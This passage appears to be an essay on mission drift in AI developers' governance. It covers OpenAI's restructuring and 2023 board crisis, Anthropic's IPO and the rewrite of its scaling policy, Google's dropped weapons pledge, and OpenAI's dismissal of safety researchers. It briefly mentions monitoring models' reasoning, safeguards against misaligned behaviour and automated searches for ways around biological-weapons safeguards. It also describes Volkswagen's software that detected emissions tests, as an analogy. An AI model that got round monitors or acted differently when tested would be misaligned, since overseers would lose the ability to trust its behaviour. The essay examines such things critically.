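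### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Hart and Zingales considered a founder about to sell shares to the public. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders, and both gave their boards unusual protection from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that they should have been more concerned about staff and technology suppliers, which it calls "superstakeholders". Both companies had given these groups large stakes in their future profits. Superstakeholders want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also halt the company by leaving.

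Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Being paid in shares changes what people want from the company. Employees on a fixed salary and suppliers waiting for payment usually prefer a steady business that will still be there next year, while shareholders gain more from a gamble that succeeds.

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by three months and reduce the company's value by 4 per cent. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 on paper, while one with only a salary would lose nothing. The shares also give their holder a reason to care about accidents that would ruin the company, but no extra reason to care about harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

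People also join these companies because they believe in the mission, and some give up a great deal for it. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that people don't always act to protect their shares, but the agreements had given departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

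### Evidence from microfinance and hospitals

Studies of how outside money affects older industries have found mixed results. One of these industries is microfinance, in which lenders make small loans to people whom banks turn away. Poorer people usually borrow less, so many researchers treat a rising average loan size as a sign of mission drift.

In 2010 Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm published a study of several hundred microfinance lenders in more than 70 countries over eleven years. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved towards city customers or away from lending to groups. Higher profits tended to go with larger loans, but so did higher costs, so a lender that became more efficient could earn more and still serve the poor.

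Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz pointed out that a larger average loan need not mean a lender has drifted. Customers who repay a first loan often qualify for a larger one, so the average rises as the lender succeeds. A lender may also take on better-off customers to subsidise poor ones. If a lender with 1,000 customers who each borrow $200 adds 100 shopkeepers who each borrow $2,000, its average loan rises from $200 to $364 without the lender dropping any poor customers. To tell whether a lender has drifted, researchers would need to know who the new borrowers are and where the profit goes.

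The case that most alarmed the industry was Compartamos, in Mexico, which began as a charity in 1990 and became a company in 2000. In April 2007 its owners, some of them charities themselves, sold about 30 per cent of it to investors for roughly $450 million. At the time it charged its borrowers, mostly poor women, close to 100 per cent a year in interest, including tax. The money from the sale went to the sellers, not into new loans. But Compartamos had charged high rates for years, and had used the profits to reach about ten times as many borrowers as in 2000. The new investors did not introduce the high rates, but they gained an interest in keeping them.

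American hospitals offer a cleaner comparison, because some have changed from nonprofit to for-profit while similar ones nearby have not. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 matched hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 points at the others. They found no significant difference in the quality of care, in the share of poor and minority patients, or in death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

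Later studies looked at hospitals bought by private equity firms, which generally aim to resell a business at a profit within a few years. Bruch, Gondi and Song (2020) compared 204 of these hospitals with 532 others. Annual net income rose by about $2.3 million more at the acquired hospitals, and some measures of care improved slightly. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) found that complications patients developed in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25 per cent at 51 acquired hospitals, relative to 259 others. Many of the acquired hospitals were already for-profit, so these results are better evidence about a type of owner than about a change of legal form.

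The 2014 study might have missed this kind of harm because it did not focus on falls and infections. A change of owner can leave the most obvious measures of a mission unchanged and still make things worse elsewhere. Researchers could find the extra falls because hospitals report them when they bill Medicare, but nobody keeps comparable records of how much an AI developer benefits humanity.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the crisis of 2023

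At first, OpenAI barely depended on investors. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to technology that would benefit the public, and to releasing it openly "when applicable". Supporters pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later reported that it had received less than $140 million in cash donations. Musk left the board in 2018.

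In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Most staff moved to it and received stakes in its profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion in total by 2023, partly as credit for its computing services.

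The cap was extremely generous. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a hundredfold return on $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. But OpenAI's founders expected artificial general intelligence to produce wealth on that scale, and the cap was meant for that case.

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was legally entitled to do this and had no shareholders to satisfy. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which promised them all jobs. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him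 were gone. Their replacements came mainly from the top of business and government.

Pfeffer and Salancik's theory explains well why the board lost. The board had the votes, but it depended on the staff's skills and Microsoft's computers. Earlier that year Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The staff also had money at stake, as they were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. During the crisis, some investors were pulling out of the deal and considering marking their OpenAI shares down to zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

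The Harvard chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about motives, and the staff had reasons besides money to object. The board had explained very little, and according to the employees' letter, directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". An employee could sincerely believe that a ruined OpenAI would benefit nobody. Because staff had both financial and sincere reasons to want Altman back, we can't tell from the crisis which mattered more. But it does show that the board's legal power depended on people it could not replace.

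### New terms and a new structure

Investors have shaped OpenAI's structure by attaching conditions to their funding. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), investors provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became more like an ordinary company and let investors own shares with no cap on profits. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

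OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares. Two months later, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman rejected the offer at once. The tender offer that Hart and Zingales describe could not have worked for OpenAI, because a nonprofit has no shareholders for a bidder to win over one at a time.

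In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The restructuring, completed in October, removed the cap on profits. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the shares and the OpenAI Foundation 26 per cent, with staff and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation still appoints all the directors. Gioino writes that it "ceded 74% control", but 74 per cent is the share of the company that others own.

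Investors therefore got the cap on their returns removed, but not control of the board. This outcome also fits resource dependence, because the two attorneys general controlled another resource OpenAI needed, permission to restructure without a court fight.

### The loss of "safely"

Fortune compared the mission statements in nine of the nonprofit's yearly tax filings, covering 2016 to 2024, and printed six versions.

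| Tax year | Main features of the wording |
|---|---|
| **2016–17** | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help to build safe AI; share plans openly |
| **2018–19** | The promise to share plans openly disappears |
| **2020** | Minor rewording |
| **2021** | The mission is now to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity |
| **2022–23** | The AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
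| **2024** | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity; "safely" and the phrase about financial return both disappear |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofits' accountability, noticed the last change. He thinks OpenAI's changes signal that it now puts profit above the safety of its products. According to Gioino, OpenAI defends the changes by saying that its words and approach have changed to "serve the same goal".

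OpenAI's new mission wording is almost the same as the wording in its 2018 Charter, written before the company had any investors. The timing still looks bad, because OpenAI filed the new wording in November 2025, just after the restructuring. The word "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI. The new wording also corrects a fault in the filings for 2021 to 2023, which confused a means with the end by making building the technology part of the mission.

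Ebrahim's stronger argument is that outsiders will find it harder to hold either board to safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. The agreements with the attorneys general partly make up for this through their rule on safety and security decisions.

The removal of the phrase about financial return has received less attention, but it is better evidence of investors' influence. OpenAI had just promised its investors uncapped profits, so it could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Removing the phrase made the stated end more accurate about how OpenAI works, and it also removed words that critics could have quoted against the company.

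### OpenAI's case for capital

OpenAI argues that its mission required the money. The donations it received would not pay for even one of today's largest models. The founders concluded that they could not compete without far more capital, and the company later said it restructured because of the limits of donations and capped profits. It could add that the nonprofit is much richer as a result. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, which made the Foundation's shares worth about $130 billion, more than all but a few charities have ever had to spend.

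This is a good argument for raising capital, but not for accepting any particular conditions. The cap allowed OpenAI to take billions from investors while reserving the largest gains for the public. Removing it would cost the public little if OpenAI were only moderately successful. The loss would be larger if OpenAI built a technology that transformed the economy, because the nonprofit would own 26 per cent of the company, and perhaps more under a further right to shares, instead of receiving everything above the cap.

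OpenAI's leaders may have judged that a smaller part of a much larger company would do more for humanity, and they may be right. If that was their reasoning, they were treating capital as a means, but they would probably say the same if growth had become their end. One way to tell the difference is to look for money that OpenAI has turned down because of the conditions attached. Few such refusals are public. The retreat of May 2025 comes closest, but it followed months of pressure from public officials and critics.

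### Musk against OpenAI

The restructuring counts as legitimate revision if the people who made it were entitled to. Musk sued in 2024, asking a court to rule that they weren't. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. The suit sought $150 billion for charity and a reversal of the restructuring. Musk also owned a rival AI developer, so the claim served his interests as a competitor as well as a founder.

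Musk's lawsuit ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026. They found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

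Deadlines of this kind suit disputes that begin with a clear event, such as a car crash, but institutions often drift without one. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took larger investments over the next few years, and removed the cap on investors' returns in 2025. A founder who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the direction is obvious may miss the deadline.

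### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI, and it too had to raise enormous sums. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Almost all the money went to Anthropic, whereas at Compartamos it went to the existing owners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

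A hostile takeover could not cause amoral drift at Anthropic while its current voting structure lasts. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the mission, chooses the other four. Someone who bought every share on the stock market therefore could not elect any director without the founders' support.

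Suppliers are harder to exclude. Five of the seven private buyers, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. These shares carry no general vote, but suppliers have other kinds of power through their contracts. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

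Anthropic has also committed to very large future payments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found that the October filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. By the time of the sale, total commitments had reached roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. The $117 billion would cover the first year but only about 13 per cent of the total. Customers, lenders or investors will have to provide most of the rest.

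The listing also affects staff, who can follow the value of their shares from minute to minute and could lose a large part of their savings in an afternoon if a model is delayed. But once they are free to sell, they can put their money elsewhere, and an engineer who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign. Employees also receive a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the staff described as a concern in the Harvard chapter have some power over the body meant to protect the mission.

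### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic discloses its duty to balance profit against other interests on the first pages of its filing, so shareholders cannot fairly complain later that the company hid it. The mission has changed little since Anthropic's early days. Willison found that a 2021 document described the purpose of developing AI as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. ABC News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and that its founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. These gifts may do a lot of good, but they do not reduce anyone's interest in a high share price, because the fund and the founders' chosen causes will receive more if the price rises.

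Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks. They include a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors. But the law requires a share prospectus to warn investors about what could lose them money, so the filing's emphasis on those risks is weak evidence of what the company cares about.

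A more serious criticism from Mowshowitz is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company will not slow down at the frontier unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the development of better AI. If Anthropic is more willing to make sacrifices than its filing suggests, shareholders may feel misled when it makes one. If the filing is accurate, people who expected the mission to come first have been trusting the company too much.

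Anthropic did put its business at risk in its dispute with the American military earlier in 2026. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to the filing, the dispute could damage the company's reputation and drive away customers.

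A company that gives its most powerful customers whatever they ask for would not have done this. But Anthropic could afford to lose the government's business, because private customers were buying more every quarter and it had no public shareholders at the time. Holding back its best model for six months would be a harder test, because Anthropic would lose revenue from all its customers at once, its share price would probably fall, and it would still have to pay for computing power.

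## Knowing deviation: when an organisation acts against an end it understands

An AI developer would be deviating knowingly if it released a dangerous model because it needed the money, while understanding that its mission required a delay. This failure is hard to prove because it depends on what people understood when they made the decision, which they seldom write down. Volkswagen is an exception, because in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to crimes in the United States and accepted a statement of facts about how its staff had cheated on emissions tests.

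In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised they could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, and still build a car that enough customers would want. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test, so that the car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test and much less on the road. Some employees objected. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

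In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road. Supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. Engineers then made the software better at recognising a test. After researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions on the road in 2014, employees misled regulators for more than a year. In August 2015 one of them disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials the truth. About 40 employees deleted files as the investigation progressed.

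This record rules out ignorance among at least the supervisors in engine development, but it does not establish what every director knew. Outsiders rarely have such a record for an AI developer, but they can still ask who knew, what the organisation had promised, whether it announced a change and who was entitled to approve one.

### Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

Volkswagen kept up an ordinary compliance system while it cheated, submitting cars for testing, applying for certificates and answering regulators' questions. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy while daily practice departs from it.

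John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many policies because governments, customers and professions expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. A school needs an official curriculum to keep its accreditation, but a teacher may find that the curriculum doesn't suit the class. The school can stay accredited and let the teacher adapt by keeping the curriculum and seldom inspecting lessons. Staff assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and nobody is keen on an inspection that might show otherwise.

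Companies do this too. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 2001 that many large American companies announced share buybacks, which investors like, and then did not carry them out. This was more common when the chief executive had more power over the board.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that an organisation can also carry out a policy faithfully even though the policy does little to serve the organisation's purpose. They called this means-ends decoupling and thought it was spreading, because auditors increasingly check that organisations do what their policies require. Suppose an AI developer runs every safety test it has promised, but its models have become so capable that the tests no longer detect danger. An auditor checking that the tests were run would find nothing wrong. Managers who know the tests are useless and keep them for show are deviating knowingly,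 while managers who haven't noticed are ignorant of what their end requires.

The Swedish management scholar Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organisations often need to be inconsistent, satisfying some demands with words and others with actions because they cannot meet them all. A city council might adopt a clean-air plan for residents and build a new road for drivers. The plan makes the road easier to build because it calms the people most likely to object. On Brunsson's account, a strong statement can make action less likely, although people usually take it as a sign that action will follow.

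Promises can also work as intended. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better software for blocking dangerous requests because its safety policy required stronger protection against chemical and biological weapons, and that it put this protection in place in May 2025. Brunsson's argument is still a good reason to compare a developer's warnings about catastrophe with what it has given up to prevent one.

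### Ethical fading

People can break a rule they understand without feeling they are doing wrong. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004) called this ethical fading. People stop seeing the moral side of a decision and treat it as an engineering or business problem. Euphemisms make this easier, as when engineers called an early version of the emissions software the "acoustic function". Repetition also makes it easier, because each step is only slightly worse than the one before.

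Weak penalties may make fading worse. In an experiment Tenbrunsel and Messick published in 1999, people played managers in an industry that had agreed to run smoke-cleaning equipment in its factories. Those who faced a small fine and little chance of being caught broke the agreement more often than those who faced no fine. The fine seems to have made them think about costs instead of right and wrong. A role-playing exercise is limited evidence about company boards, but it suggests that a token penalty for breaking a safety pledge could do more harm than no penalty.

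Someone whose sense of the moral issue has faded knows the rule and the facts but does not connect them, much like Aristotle's drunk, who recites Empedocles without understanding the words. A colleague's objection can restore the connection. After employees objected to the software in 2006, Volkswagen's supervisors had little excuse for treating it as a technical matter.

### The competitor's dilemma

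Competition gives AI developers a standing reason to act against ends they understand. Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to keep a safeguard that slows them down, such as three months of testing before each release. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

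If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. The figures cover only the developers' own interests. The public, which bears much of the harm from an accident, could lose far more.

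Now suppose each can verify what the other is doing before it releases a model. A can promise to keep the safeguard for as long as B does, and B can promise the same. Neither can get 4 any more, because the other would immediately drop the safeguard too. Each is left to choose between 3 and 2, so both keep the safeguard.

Verification usually takes time, so how much delay can such a bargain survive? Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of another round after each release. B keeps the safeguard until it discovers that A has dropped it, then drops its own for good. If A keeps the safeguard throughout, its expected total is 30.

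| Releases before B responds | A's expected total from dropping the safeguard |
|---|---|
| **1** | 22.0 |
| **3** | 25.4 |
| **6** | 29.4 |
| **7** | 30.4 |
| **Never** | 40.0 |

A gains from cheating only if it can hide the cheating for seven releases or more. But if the chance of another round falls below a half, A does better by cheating even when B finds out straight after the first release. Developers who expect one company to win the race soon therefore have less reason to cooperate, however good the inspectors are.

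A developer that drops a safeguard to get a payoff of 2 rather than 1 is usually deviating knowingly. It can argue, though, that dropping the safeguard might serve its mission better if being the only developer to keep it would merely give the lead to a more reckless rival. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to justify withdrawing its best-known promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards for the next level of dangerous capability were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had made the risk acceptable.

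The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic at first reserved for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the American government to act.

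On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in force, but stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, became industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials end. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible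 for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The competitor's dilemma lay behind these reasons. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

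### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect, with its reasons and a log of the differences. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This looks like legitimate revision, judged by how the change was announced and who has the authority to make it.

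The reasons are weaker. Anthropic knew from the start that it might not manage the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be coordinating them by the time they were needed. It wrote the exception because it foresaw that rivals might be careless. In February it conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones race ahead, had "not yet arisen", and the exception already covered that situation.

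The discovery that the thresholds were ambiguous was a better reason for changing the policy, but it mainly supports writing clearer thresholds. Before the change, when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it reported that this was feasible at reasonable cost.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it on a closer look. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, but using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They thought it more honest to drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the extra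 openness, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

One of their reasons for not worrying more is that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. But this is also a reason to worry, because if well-informed readers doubted the promise while the public believed it, Anthropic was getting more trust than the promise justified.

Anthropic says it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep, so "withdrawn" is more accurate than "broken", the word critics have used. The critics have a stronger case that Anthropic gave the wrong impression of how binding the promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses having himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic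 had always been free to revise the policy, but Williams and Freund found that many people had read the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Some observers still think the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and fifteen other companies promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 did not mention this promise. The company can reconcile the announcement with the promise by choosing thresholds that allow what it wants to do, but then the promise means very little.

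### From promised pause to voluntary pause

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay a model capable of automating top-level research until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet do so.

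The old and new policies differ most clearly when two developers adopt the same rule and neither can find out what the other is doing. Anthropic's old rule would make both keep the safeguard, because each needed evidence of a careless rival before lowering its own. The new rule would let both drop it, because it binds a developer only when there is evidence that its rival is careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. Good verification of what rivals are doing would therefore strengthen the new promises more than any change in their wording.

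Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, the new public assessments of danger, and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted reports, which previously were open to all staff with regular clearance and now have to reach at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises do not cover.

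So far the company has kept to its new routine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its safety goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

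The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to settle. In February Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the threshold would be met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had probably doubled the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

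Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model reached this level before the required safeguards were ready. The new policy calls for security and monitoring projects and a Risk Report that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic removed the automatic pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds. It said when it removed the pause that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it was open about the timing, but the timing still makes the withdrawal look more convenient.

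*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November, twelve days after it priced its shares, that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is better evidence of the company's operative end than any policy wording, because delay costs a listed company money and may annoy its new shareholders.

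The pause covers general release, but the danger in automated research arises largely inside the company, where models can help build their successors. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues that the industry must slow down. He also proposes laws that would include outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This partly answers Williams and Freund, who had complained that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That resembles the old promise, but with no threshold and nobody outside the company to judge when to stop. A voluntary pause may protect people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals and governments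 cannot plan around it because Anthropic may end it at any time.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google handled a similar change less openly. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

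In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, announced updated principles and wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They did not point out that the pledge was gone, but journalists who compared the old and new pages reported the change.

Google was entitled to make the change, and it had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But a revision is only partly open if readers have to compare two versions to find it. Google's reason is also weak by the test of foreseeability, because it wrote the pledge during a dispute over military work and could hardly have been surprised that governments wanted AI for national security. This criticism does not depend on whether Google went on to build a weapon. The deletion alone does not show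 that Google acted against its principles while they were in force.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has an exception much like Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version, a model with High capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs strong safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

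In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at this level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The fault was poor drafting if staff had settled on this reading before they tested the model, but if they adopted it because the safeguards were missing, they changed the promise to fit their conduct. Only internal drafts and messages could show which happened.

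OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, from 2026. A gap between two such documents can have legal consequences, because California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. A company could therefore make its strongest promises in a voluntary document and weaker ones in the document the law covers. Anthropic, too, keeps a separate framework for its legal obligations. This can be innocent, since a voluntary policy can go further than the law and change more quickly. But where two frameworks differ, the developer should state which one governs model releases, because otherwise managers can pick the more convenient one each time.

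A framework also needs people to apply it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders on hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Spreading specialists across a company can bring them closer to the engineers who build the models, but the change becomes decoupling if the framework stays on the website and nobody has the time or authority to delay a release.

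### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The news became public on 1 October.

OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers "after a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not give details. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers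 in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, says the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while it was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. The letter says this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

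Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email account, which Wang had been given for recruiting. Wang had asked the IT department to remove the access, but the department did not. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about whether OpenAI's newest models could be monitored.

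Both accounts could be partly true. Safety researchers can mishandle confidential information while doing useful work, and a company must be able to discipline them for it. But if the rules were as unsettled as the letter claims, calling them "clear" was unfair. OpenAI's duty to its former staff may limit what it can publish, but it could still let its Safety and Security Committee, or an outside lawyer, compare the three cases with the written rules and with how it treated other employees who did similar things.

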